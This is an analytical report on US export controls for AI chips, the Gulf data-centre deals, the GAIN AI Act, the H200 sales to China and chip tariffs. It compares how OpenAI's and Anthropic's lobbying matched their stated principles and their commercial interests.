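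The rule divided the world into three tiers. Companies based in the United States or in 18 close partners, among them Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely in those countries once they certified that they would meet certain conditions. China, Macau and the other places under an American arms embargo stayed under the existing strict controls. The middle tier covered every other country, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia as well as India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland.

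Officials cared mainly about quantity, because they could let small numbers of chips go nearly anywhere and still keep the biggest training runs in trusted places. They measured computing power in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the time, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (989 × 16).

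Chips could have reached the UAE by several routes:

| Route | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, whole country, to the end of 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the UAE gave Washington security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved Emirati operator, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
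| One approved Emirati operator, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| One approved Emirati operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |
| One approved American operator | 7 per cent of its computing worldwide | Depends on its size |

Chips for approved operators did not count against the host country's cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Several approved operators could therefore have built in the UAE, each with its own quota. Approval required strict physical and computer security and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a promise not to use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance. Carnegie named G42, an Emirati technology group, as a possible applicant. The Bureau set the quotas to keep these operators' clusters about a year behind the size it expected frontier training to need.

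The limits were small compared with a gigawatt data centre. If each of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips draws 2 kilowatts, counting servers and cooling, a gigawatt runs 500,000 of them. At 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, each chip has a TPP of 40,000, which gives the whole site 20 billion. That is about 25 times the UAE's ordinary cap and four times what one approved Emirati operator could have owned in 2027. An approved American company could have put a gigawatt there only if it had about 14 gigawatts of similar computing worldwide. A first stage of 200 megawatts would have a TPP of 4 billion, which one approved Emirati operator could just have owned by the end of 2026.

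The Trump administration withdrew the rule before companies had to comply with most of it. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security told its officials not to enforce the rule. The Bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries in the second tier. Industry had been making similar complaints since the winter. *America Last* (2025), by the cloud company Oracle, called the rule "simply incomprehensible and unworkable" and argued that it would help China's Belt and Road programme of foreign infrastructure.

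The formal repeal took another eighteen months. In early 2026 the administration floated a replacement that was stricter and more complex than Biden's, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*. A different rule took effect that November. It removes most of the diffusion rule and restores older licence requirements for groups of countries, one of which includes the UAE, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients.

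### What the labs asked for

OpenAI (2025) sent its proposals to the White House on 13 March, in response to a public request for ideas on AI policy. It wanted to keep the three tiers but "expand the number of countries in Tier I" by admitting those that committed to democratic principles for AI and posed little risk of diverting chips. It also asked the government to "eliminate country caps on compute". OpenAI made this request in its policy for the top tier, which had no such caps under the rule, so it probably meant that the caps should no longer apply to countries promoted from the middle tier.

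Under OpenAI's proposal, the middle tier would shrink to countries with "a history of failing to prevent" the diversion of chips and other American technology to China and its allies. Data centres in those countries could still buy advanced chips if they had top-tier security and extra safeguards. China would stay shut out. OpenAI asked officials to apply "a commercial growth lens" to the market outside China.

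The UAE fits badly into this scheme. OpenAI's test for the top tier was whether a country deployed AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens", and the UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies without political parties. A country that failed the test but had no record of leaking chips would belong to no tier. OpenAI also suggested that companies based in top-tier countries should keep control of the data centres there. An Emirati-owned campus could meet that condition only if Washington had put the UAE in the top tier.

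Anthropic (2025) answered the same White House request and made national security the first of its two priorities. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* noted that Anthropic's support for stronger chip controls set it apart from Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic gave its detailed position on 29 April in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), asking the administration to "preserve the Diffusion Framework and take further action to strengthen it". It also wanted to keep the deadline because Chinese firms were already stockpiling chips and would use any delay to buy more.

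Anthropic's most specific request was that officials "closely examine and reduce" the limit of 1,700 H100s below which middle-tier buyers needed no licence. An order of that size was worth about $40 million. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic's summary of its comment, warned that smugglers could make repeated purchases just under the limit. The limit applied to each buyer, so 30 shell companies could together have bought more in a year than the UAE's whole ordinary cap. Exporters had to report any shipment above roughly 200 H100s, but no official would have reviewed the orders beforehand.

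Anthropic did not ask Washington to exclude the Gulf, and proposed letting middle-tier countries with good security obtain more chips, perhaps by signing agreements with the American government. A country at high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement before it hosted data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. The agreement would require the country to align its export controls with America's, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

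The comment also contains an argument closer to Anthropic's own business. Anthropic argued that chips and grid equipment were so scarce that companies could not build both in America and overseas in the near term. Caps abroad would keep construction at home, and foreign governments that wanted large-scale computing would have to invest in American infrastructure. Anthropic acknowledged that American labs were short of compute. Under such a policy, a lab that built at home would benefit from less competition for chips and more foreign capital for American data centres.

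Anthropic's support for the rule drew public criticism from Nvidia. After Anthropic mentioned smugglers who packed GPUs with live lobsters, Nvidia said that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales". Anthropic relied mainly on Google's and Amazon's chips at the time, so annoying Nvidia was less risky for it than for OpenAI.

### Stargate UAE

Two days after the Bureau stopped enforcement, President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled a campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a plan for 5 gigawatts of data centres, starting with one gigawatt, with G42 leading a group of American partners. A week later OpenAI announced that it would take part in the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE. G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia,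 Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank were also partners. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

The US and UAE governments had also made an agreement. According to the White House, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home, and to tighten its protections against diversion. The agreement is similar in form to those Anthropic had proposed, but the published summary has too little detail to show whether it met Anthropic's conditions.

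The project still needed chip licences, because the United States had required them for the UAE since 2023. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in May 2025 that the governments were discussing 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. That November, the Commerce Department announced a much smaller approval for G42, equivalent to 35,000 GB300s, the successor to the GB200. That is 1.4 to 2.1 billion TPP, depending on how one rates the newer chip. The diffusion rule would have let one approved Emirati operator own about as much that winter. The rule's withdrawal may therefore have given OpenAI's partner few extra chips at first, though it removed the fixed ceiling on later stages.

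Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that the campus's first two buildings, which total 200 megawatts, were complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that commissioning was about to begin and that builders were preparing for the next phase. The rest of the campus is less certain. Stan (2026), citing Reuters in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, reports that after Iran named the site as a target, the UAE began replacing its plan for a single ten-square-mile campus with smaller, hardened sites across the country.

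OpenAI has meanwhile built closer ties with Abu Dhabi. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported in November that the company had signed agreements there on energy, investment and public services. Gulf funds were also reportedly in talks to join an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

### Anthropic and the Gulf's money

Anthropic was at first wary of investors from the Gulf. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake in Anthropic in 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers for national security reasons. But the largest buyer was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund.

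In July 2025 WIRED published parts of a message from Amodei to his staff. He wrote that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, although this would probably enrich "dictators". He argued that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without access to that money Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He wasn't happy about the decision, but thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business to follow.

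Amodei still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf because they would give authoritarian governments a hold on the AI supply chain, but he thought a purely financial stake would give them much less leverage. He admitted that investors who might fund the next round would gain some soft power, and that the largest sums might be hard to get without further concessions. He also thought rivals' willingness to build in the Gulf had put Anthropic at a disadvantage, which the investment would partly offset.

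The Qatar Investment Authority took part in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that also backs OpenAI, co-led its $30 billion round in February 2026. Anthropic named both investors but did not publish their shares. Anthropic has avoided Emirati data centres, but Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42, the company building OpenAI's data centre in the UAE.

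### Would the Gulf have turned to China?

OpenAI's main argument for building abroad is that other countries will otherwise adopt Chinese AI. In its March proposals, OpenAI called preventing this "winning diffusion" and warned that investors' money would flow to projects backed by China's Communist Party if Washington moved slowly. Even the Bureau of Industry and Security accepted in its rule that American developers might need large clusters abroad to keep their lead. Anthropic partly agrees. Chhabra (2025), who leads its national security policy, told senators in December that the United States was also competing "to build and shape the global AI ecosystem".

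The argument is weaker for chips than for models. Huawei could not have supplied anything close to the equivalent of half a million GB200s in 2025 or 2026, so a Gulf state without American chips could not have bought a gigawatt-scale alternative from China. It could have used Chinese models, since several of the best are free to download. But the diffusion rule put no new limits on using American models over the internet, so Emiratis could have used ChatGPT without a giant data centre at home. OpenAI's case therefore depends on how much the Emirati government cared about having the hardware on its own territory. It may have cared a great deal, since it was ready to pay for matching data centres in America.

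Critics worry about moving scarce, strategically important AI chips to the Gulf, where Washington has less control over them. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to keep most of the computing for frontier training in the United States and to demand "robust security guardrails" on data centres overseas. As evidence of smuggling, Anthropic cited a case in which prosecutors in Singapore alleged a $390 million scheme to move servers with Nvidia chips to the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

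Smugglers would probably target other sites before Stargate UAE, because American companies will operate it and would easily notice missing racks. Remote use of the chips is harder to detect. Washington has since acted on that risk. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing, about 760 H100s. The rule doesn't address a host government's leverage over buildings on its soil or the danger from Iranian missiles.

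The objection about authoritarian governments applies to both labs. OpenAI is helping the Emirati state acquire computing power, while Anthropic is helping the Emirati and Qatari states grow richer. Amodei's distinction has some merit, because a minority stake, unlike computing power, can't be used to run a surveillance programme. His defence of taking the money is weaker, because a company that must stay at the frontier whatever the consequences could use the same argument to justify almost any investor.

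### How much the case reveals

The labs' submissions on the diffusion rule are direct lobbying, the best of the four grades of evidence. The evidence on Stargate UAE is weaker. OpenAI announced the project itself, but its lobbying report for the quarter in which G42 got its approval is broadly worded and does not connect it with the Emirati chip licences. The source for Anthropic's memo is a press account of the leaked text, which deserves more weight than an unnamed official's recollection. The memo is evidence of Amodei's reasons, not of lobbying. Anthropic's own funding announcements confirm that the company acted on those reasons.

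This case is a fairly good test of whether OpenAI followed its stated principle or its interest. The principle was AI on democratic terms, while its interest lay in a site with ample capital and electricity. OpenAI asked for looser rules in March and by May had joined a project that needed room to expand. It may well have believed that the campus would keep the UAE from aligning with China, so its choice doesn't prove indifference to security. But it had proposed that countries pass a test of political freedom to get the best access, and then chose a first foreign partner that would have struggled to pass.

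Anthropic's comment on the rule is much weaker evidence of its motives, because a lab that cared only about its own supply could have submitted it too. Its reluctance to put training clusters in the Gulf is more informative, because Amodei thought it put the company at some disadvantage. But he is the only source for that, and Anthropic had Amazon and Google to build for it elsewhere. The clearest test was Gulf investment, some of which Anthropic had treated as a security risk in 2024. It relaxed that position in 2025, when it had more to lose by refusing. Investors' money pays for chips, so the same decision also protected its hardware supply.

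## The GAIN AI Act and priority for American chip buyers

Anthropic had argued in its comment on the diffusion rule that chips were too scarce for companies to build large data centres both at home and overseas. In the autumn of 2025, Congress considered a bill that also assumed chips were scarce. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers offer advanced accelerators to American customers before selling them to China. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic reportedly supported it, and Nvidia fought it. The bill failed, but a version of its shortage test entered the export rules in January 2026.

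### How first refusal would have worked

The House Select Committee on the CCP's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) was introduced that October by the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar. It would have required chipmakers to get a licence to send powerful data-centre accelerators to any of about two dozen "countries of concern", including China, or to companies based there. Each applicant would have had to certify that it had given American buyers a right of first refusal, and the Commerce Department would have had to deny any application without that certification.

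If Nvidia had agreed to sell 100,000 accelerators to a Chinese cloud company, it would first have had to announce the sale publicly and give American buyers at least 15 days to enquire. It would then have had to give preference to an American lab that asked for 20,000 of the chips on the same terms, provided the lab took material steps to complete the purchase within 15 business days.

Nvidia could have sold the other 80,000 to China only if it met three further conditions. It had to have no backlog of American orders for that chip or a comparable one. It had to have no reasonable expectation that the sale would cause a backlog, or reduce production for American buyers, over the next 12 months. And it could not offer the Chinese company a better price or better terms than Americans received.

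Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* stresses that the bill was "not an export ban", but in a shortage its backlog condition would have come close to one. The bill defined a backlog as a documented request from any American buyer that the seller could not fill within standard lead times. Read literally, one university with an overdue order for 64 chips could have held up an entire sale to China. But if every customer waited a year, a chipmaker could have argued that a year was the standard lead time and that no order was late.

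The bill barred officials from choosing among American buyers, so Anthropic would have had no better legal claim to a chip than a start-up or a bank. In practice, the companies with the most money and with data centers that had power and space for more chips would have been best placed to use the priority for American buyers.

A separate clause would have let American companies that the Commerce Department designated as "trusted" ship accelerators to any country outside the list of concern without the usual licence, as long as they kept ownership and control of the chips. A trusted company would have needed strong security and yearly audits, and it could not have placed most of its computing power outside the United States. Once designated, Amazon or Microsoft could have equipped its own data centres in the Gulf without waiting for a licence. The clause would not have covered chips that G42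 owned at Stargate UAE.

### Backers and opponents

The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill, the NDAA, which it passed in early October 2025. The House version did not include it, according to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025). The two chambers therefore had to negotiate the matter, and companies lobbied hard during the negotiations.

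On 13 November the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon had joined Microsoft in backing the Act. According to the Reuters summary in Ammon News, *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*, Microsoft had supported the Act publicly, and officials at Amazon's cloud unit had told Senate staff privately that they supported it too. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and Anthropic did not immediately respond to its questions.

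The evidence that Anthropic supported the Act is reasonably good but indirect. The Journal attributed the claim to unnamed people, according to extracts in *Daily*, from the newsletter chipbriefing. Aquia Group lobbied on the Act for Anthropic, and Anthropic has long asked for tighter chip controls, both of which are consistent with the report.

OpenAI has no public position on record, although rivals for chips such as Amazon and Microsoft took sides. *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025), a Reuters report in Business Recorder, names Meta and Google as large chip buyers that had not taken a side, but does not list OpenAI among the supporters or the neutrals. OpenAI's lobbying report for that quarter is too broadly worded to show its position. OpenAI had a commercial reason to stay out, since it relied mostly on Nvidia's chips and Nvidia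 had announced in September that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. That may be why it stayed silent, but this is a guess.

The White House was lukewarm at first. David Sacks, its lead official on AI, told the Act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, that it would have limited impact because the Commerce Department already regulated chip exports. A week after the Journal's story, the White House was lobbying against the Act, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Trivium China's *White House pushes back on chip legislation* (2025). Congress left the Act out of the final defence bill in December. BillTrack50's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) records that the separate House bill was still in committee the following spring. Its Senate counterpart was also still in committee.

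### Were American buyers going short?

Nvidia mainly argued that the Act solved a problem that did not exist, because the company never deprived American customers in order to serve other countries. Its executives had made that argument harder to defend in August 2025, when they told investors that its H100 and H200 accelerators had sold out. Nvidia then explained that cloud companies had rented out all the chips they owned, and that it could still fill new orders. The distinction matters because a start-up that cannot rent an H200 may still be able to buy one, if it has the money and somewhere to install it.

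Supporters of the act pointed to the shortage of chips. In their *Letter to Congress* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the think tank American Compass argued that China competed for the same scarce hardware through direct sales and grey markets. ARI also noted that in late 2024, Blackwell, Nvidia's newest line at the time, was booked out for roughly 12 months. ARI's president, Brad Carson, argued that because supply was limited, "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. can't use".

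Carson's claim is too strong. It holds if chips are the scarce input and Americans want the chip in question. A lab short of electricity wants the most computing per watt, so it would probably pass over an older or weaker accelerator made for China. Supporters have a better argument, which is that making a weaker chip for China can use up packaging capacity and HBM needed to make a stronger one for an American buyer.

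Amazon and Microsoft, which backed the bill, had cast doubt on the chip shortage. Two weeks before the Journal's story, Amazon's chief executive told investors that "maybe the bottleneck is power", and Microsoft's finance chief said her company had been short of space or power rather than processors. Brookings, which receives donations from both companies, cited these remarks in arguing against the Act. If the remarks were accurate, first refusal on chips would have done little for Amazon and Microsoft in the near term, and the exemption for data centres abroad may have been the part they wanted. investingLive (2025) reported that the Act's corporate supporters favoured that clause because it would ease their global operations.

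Brookings also objected that a buyer who knows a third party can take over a deal at the last minute will offer less for it, and that public notices would tell foreign chipmakers what their American competitors were about to sell. It added that a delay at a factory the chipmaker doesn't control might cause a backlog, and officials could decide in hindsight that the chipmaker should have foreseen the problem. Other opponents, as Mondaq summarises, argued more broadly that strict controls would alienate partners and that America should export its whole range of AI technology so that foreign buyers don't turn to rivals. These are fair points about the drawbacks of controls, but they would matter less to someone who, like Amodei, thinks that selling China the chips is dangerous under any terms.

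### The shortage test in the H200 rule

President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has larger and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Until then, officials had presumed that they would deny licences for such sales. They would now consider each application for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips on its merits, if the exporter supplied a set of certificates. More powerful chips stayed under the presumption of denial.

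Some of the certificates resemble those in the GAIN AI Act:

| | GAIN AI Act, House bill | H200 rule, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to American buyers | At least 15 days, in public | None |
| Existing orders | No American backlog for the same or a comparable chip | No delay to American orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips |
| Future supply | No foreseeable backlog or loss of production for 12 months | No diversion of foundry capacity from American users |
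| Limit on quantity | None | Half the computing power of the same product shipped to American users |
| Without the certificate | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Data centres abroad | Licence exemption for trusted American companies | No exemption |

Under the quantity limit, an exporter that has shipped a million H200s to American users can send up to 500,000 to China. Independent laboratories in the United States must also test a sample from each shipment, and the exporter must describe how the Chinese buyer will keep out forbidden remote users, such as the Chinese military.

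The GAIN AI Act would have added the shortage test to existing controls, while the Bureau's rule made it a condition for relaxing them. The rule protects only orders for use in the United States, so it would not cover an American lab's order for a site in Abu Dhabi. American buyers are not told of a sale to China in advance, and the main check is the Bureau's promise to confirm the exporter's claims by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. Congress has since taken up the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write some of the rule's security requirements into law, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026).

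### Moolenaar's argument about memory

Moolenaar wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in the week of the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that he called the DRAM shortage an "immediate challenge" under the new conditions. He argued that every accelerator needs DRAM, which was already in short supply, so an exporter could certify only a limited number of sales to China without causing a shortage in America.

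Each H200 carries 141 gigabytes of HBM, and Nvidia's later B300 carries 288 gigabytes of the same generation, so the memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for about 49,000 B300s. If an American customer is waiting for B300s because Nvidia cannot get enough HBM, making new H200s for China lengthens the wait.

It is less clear whether the rule requires officials to count memory. "Foundry" usually means a contract manufacturer such as TSMC, and the big memory firms make their own designs, so the clause on foundry capacity may not apply to them. The clause on delayed orders fits Moolenaar's argument better because it covers delays to any of the exporter's advanced chips, whatever the cause. His argument is also stronger for new production than for H200s already in a warehouse, whose memory is hard to reuse.

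### Licences and shipments

The Commerce Department does not seem to have treated the memory shortage as much of an obstacle. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that the Bureau had approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD accelerators that companies had sought to sell to China, about a quarter. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The totals alone don't show whether a shortage test, a security concern or a slow queue held back the rest.

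Far fewer chips have reached Chinese data centres. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Reuters (in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

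Beijing was responsible for much of the delay. It restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November without Beijing's approval to import them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia said that month, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October.

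These figures are hard to reconcile. $2.4 billion buys about 100,000 chips at roughly $23,500 each, the H100 price implied by Anthropic's comment. Sales in earlier quarters cannot explain the other half a million if exports were still minimal in July. Nvidia or its distributors may still own many of the chips in Hong Kong, or Reuters' number may be too high. If the number is right, China's government has kept more H200s out of Chinese data centres than the American shortage test visibly has, and American buyers have not been able to use those chips either.

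### What support for the Act reveals

The GAIN AI Act matched both Anthropic's principles and its commercial interests, because it would have kept AI chips from China and left more for American buyers. The Act's overseas exemption would also have helped Amazon and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic with computing power.

Those two companies are the best evidence that support for the Act reveals little about a company's motives. Neither has built its public identity on the dangers of powerful AI, yet both backed the bill. Commercial interest did not guarantee support, since Meta and Google stayed neutral. If half of purely commercial buyers would back such a bill, as two of these four did, and 90 per cent of principled labs would, Anthropic's support raises the probability that it acted on principle only from 50 to 64 per cent. Four companies are far too few to make that estimate reliable.

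Anthropic took some risk by opposing Nvidia. Five days after the Journal's story, Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. The companies must have been negotiating while Anthropic was reportedly backing a bill that Nvidia opposed. This is slight evidence that Anthropic acted on principle, though Amazon and Microsoft took a similar risk for commercial reasons, and Nvidia went ahead with the deal.

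The Act's form also fits awkwardly with Anthropic's stated reasons. Amodei later compared selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, but the Act would give American customers first refusal rather than ban the sales. A lab that fully believed the comparison would want a ban. It could still have backed the GAIN AI Act as the strongest measure with a chance of passing, especially if it expected American orders to stay in backlog for years.

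## Chip tariffs and tax credits for data centres

The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority for chips. A chip tariff makes those buyers pay more, so both labs have a commercial reason to oppose one. In January 2026 the Trump administration imposed a 25 per cent tariff on a few AI chips but exempted those bound for large American data centres. Three months earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House for a tax credit that could have covered about a third of the cost of such a data centre. This request is well documented, but it is much harder to establish what either lab thinks of the tariff.

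### The national security tariff

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets a president tax or restrict imports without a new vote in Congress. The Commerce Department must first investigate and find that the imports threaten national security, as the law firm Thompson Hine explains. The department has 270 days to report. It opened its semiconductor investigation in April 2025 and finished on 22 December, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*.

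*Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a presidential proclamation in the Federal Register, states that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of those it needs. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, recommended a narrow tariff while officials negotiated with chip-producing countries. A broader, "significant" tariff would follow, with relief for companies that invested in American chip production.

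The narrow tariff took effect on 15 January 2026. It covers a chip, or a product containing one, only if its processing performance and memory speed both fall within set bands:

| | Total processing performance | Memory speed, gigabytes a second | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First band | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| Second band | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

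The tariff's performance bands have upper limits, and Nvidia's GB200, at about 40,000, exceeds them. A lab can therefore import the newest accelerators without paying this duty, even if it qualifies for no exemption.

The upper limits make more sense as part of the policy on China. Trump had said the government would take a 25 per cent cut of the H200 sales he was allowing there. Importers owe the duty on chips made in Taiwan that pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. The proclamation bars them from reclaiming it when they re-export the chips, as importers often can with other goods. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* interprets the measure as a tax on chips not intended for American use. In practice, the tariff works more like a fee on sales to China than a tax on American AI.

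The proclamation exempts seven uses and lets Lutnick add more. A site counts as a US data centre only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A lab that rented a smaller site might still claim the exemption for research and development, which the proclamation defines broadly. Both labs earn far too much to use the exemption for start-ups.

Hsiao (2026) says in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that the data-centre exemption let $143.2 billion of processing units enter the country in the first half of 2026 largely without paying the chip tariff. This probably overstates the exemption's effect, because many of the machines that data centres were buying by then contained chips outside the two bands, so the tariff would not have applied to them anyway.

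### Two broader tariffs in preparation

The exemption matters more for any future changes to the tariff than for the tariff as it stands. Under the proclamation, Lutnick had to update Trump by 1 July on the market for data-centre chips, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, found that the department had published nothing by late August, although the proclamation did not require publication.

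That month Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* relayed a report that the second phase might drop the data-centre exemption. In September Lutnick confirmed he wanted a broad tariff and said companies committing to American manufacturing would be exempt, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. That exemption would help TSMC more than an AI lab, because labs have no factories to commit.

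Servers may also face a tariff under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which deals with unfair foreign trade practices. On 25 November USTR (2026), the president's trade office, ruled that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies burdened American commerce. *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the office proposed tariffs, capped at 15 per cent for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union, that could take effect only after a hearing on 25 January 2027.

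*301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026) reports that the draft Section 301 tariff on Taiwan exempts servers, processors and chips. Power supplies, batteries and fans imported separately would be subject to the tariff unless they were for civil aircraft. The policy is meant to bring manufacturing back to the United States, but a company that imported parts to assemble a rack in Texas would pay the tariff on some of them, while a finished rack would enter free of it.

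In early December 2026, then, the narrow tariff and its exemptions were still in force, and the broader tariffs were still plans.

### What 25 per cent would add to an order

Suppose a cloud company imports 100,000 H200s for a lab at an assumed $25,000 each, and Nvidia doesn't lower its price to offset the duty. The duty would be

0.25 × 100,000 × $25,000 = $625 million.

The cloud company owes no duty if the chips go to an American data centre that meets the 100-megawatt test. If no exemption applies, the order costs $3.125 billion instead of $2.5 billion, and a lab with only $2.5 billion to spend gets 80,000 chips instead of 100,000. If the cloud company recovers the duty through rent over five years of constant use, each chip costs the lab about 14 cents more an hour.

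The next table adds a newer accelerator at an assumed $40,000.

| Import of 100,000 chips | Price before duty | Duty in December 2026 | Duty under a broad 25 per cent tariff with no exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s for a large US data centre | $2.5 billion | None | $625 million |
| H200s passing through to China | $2.5 billion | $625 million | $625 million |
| Newer accelerators for a US data centre | $4 billion | None | $1 billion |

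The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association for technology companies, estimates in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) that a 25 per cent tariff on chips and servers is equivalent to a 15.6 per cent tax on building a data centre. This implies that the taxed hardware makes up about 62 per cent of the cost. For a one-gigawatt site assumed to cost $50 billion, the tariff would come to $7.8 billion.

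CCIA's larger claim, that such tariffs would cost America about $180 billion a year, is weaker. The association estimates that $900 billion of planned investment would be "at risk" over five years, and $180 billion is a fifth of that, which assumes that companies would cancel all of it. An earlier version of the estimate, according to Stan, included projects that companies would delay or build abroad, though a lab could still use a data centre in Canada.

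### Who has lobbied on the tariffs

CCIA wants the government to keep the data-centre exemption, extend it to sites below 100 megawatts and include it in any Section 301 tariffs. It argues that a tariff meant to counter overcapacity makes no sense for goods in short supply. Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops* reports similar warnings from other technology groups in August. The case for a tariff is that if data centres can import every chip duty-free, their owners have less reason to pay extra for chips made in America, and the country stays reliant on Taiwan.

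Both labs treat AI as a national security issue, so that argument should carry some weight with them. But the two lobbying reports compared earlier show no lobbying on tariffs by either lab. Either lab could still have responded to an agency's request for comments on a tariff, which those reports would not show. The positions of trade associations such as CCIA and ITI can't be assumed to be the labs' own.

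### OpenAI's request for a tax credit

OpenAI took a clear position on subsidies in a letter of 27 October 2025 from its chief global affairs officer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (Lehane, 2025). The office had asked the public which federal rules were holding AI back. The letter is direct evidence of OpenAI's position, although the company's lobbying report for that quarter does not mention a tax credit.

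Lehane wanted to widen the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which Congress created to bring chip production back to the United States. It refunds 35 per cent of what companies invest in chip factories and in factories for chipmaking equipment, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Lehane asked the White House to work with Congress to extend it to:

- the rest of the chip manufacturing supply chain;
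- grid components such as transformers, and the special steel they need;
- the production of AI servers;
- AI data centres.

He argued that this would lower the cost of capital, draw in private money and "accelerate the AI build in the US". The letter does not mention tariffs.

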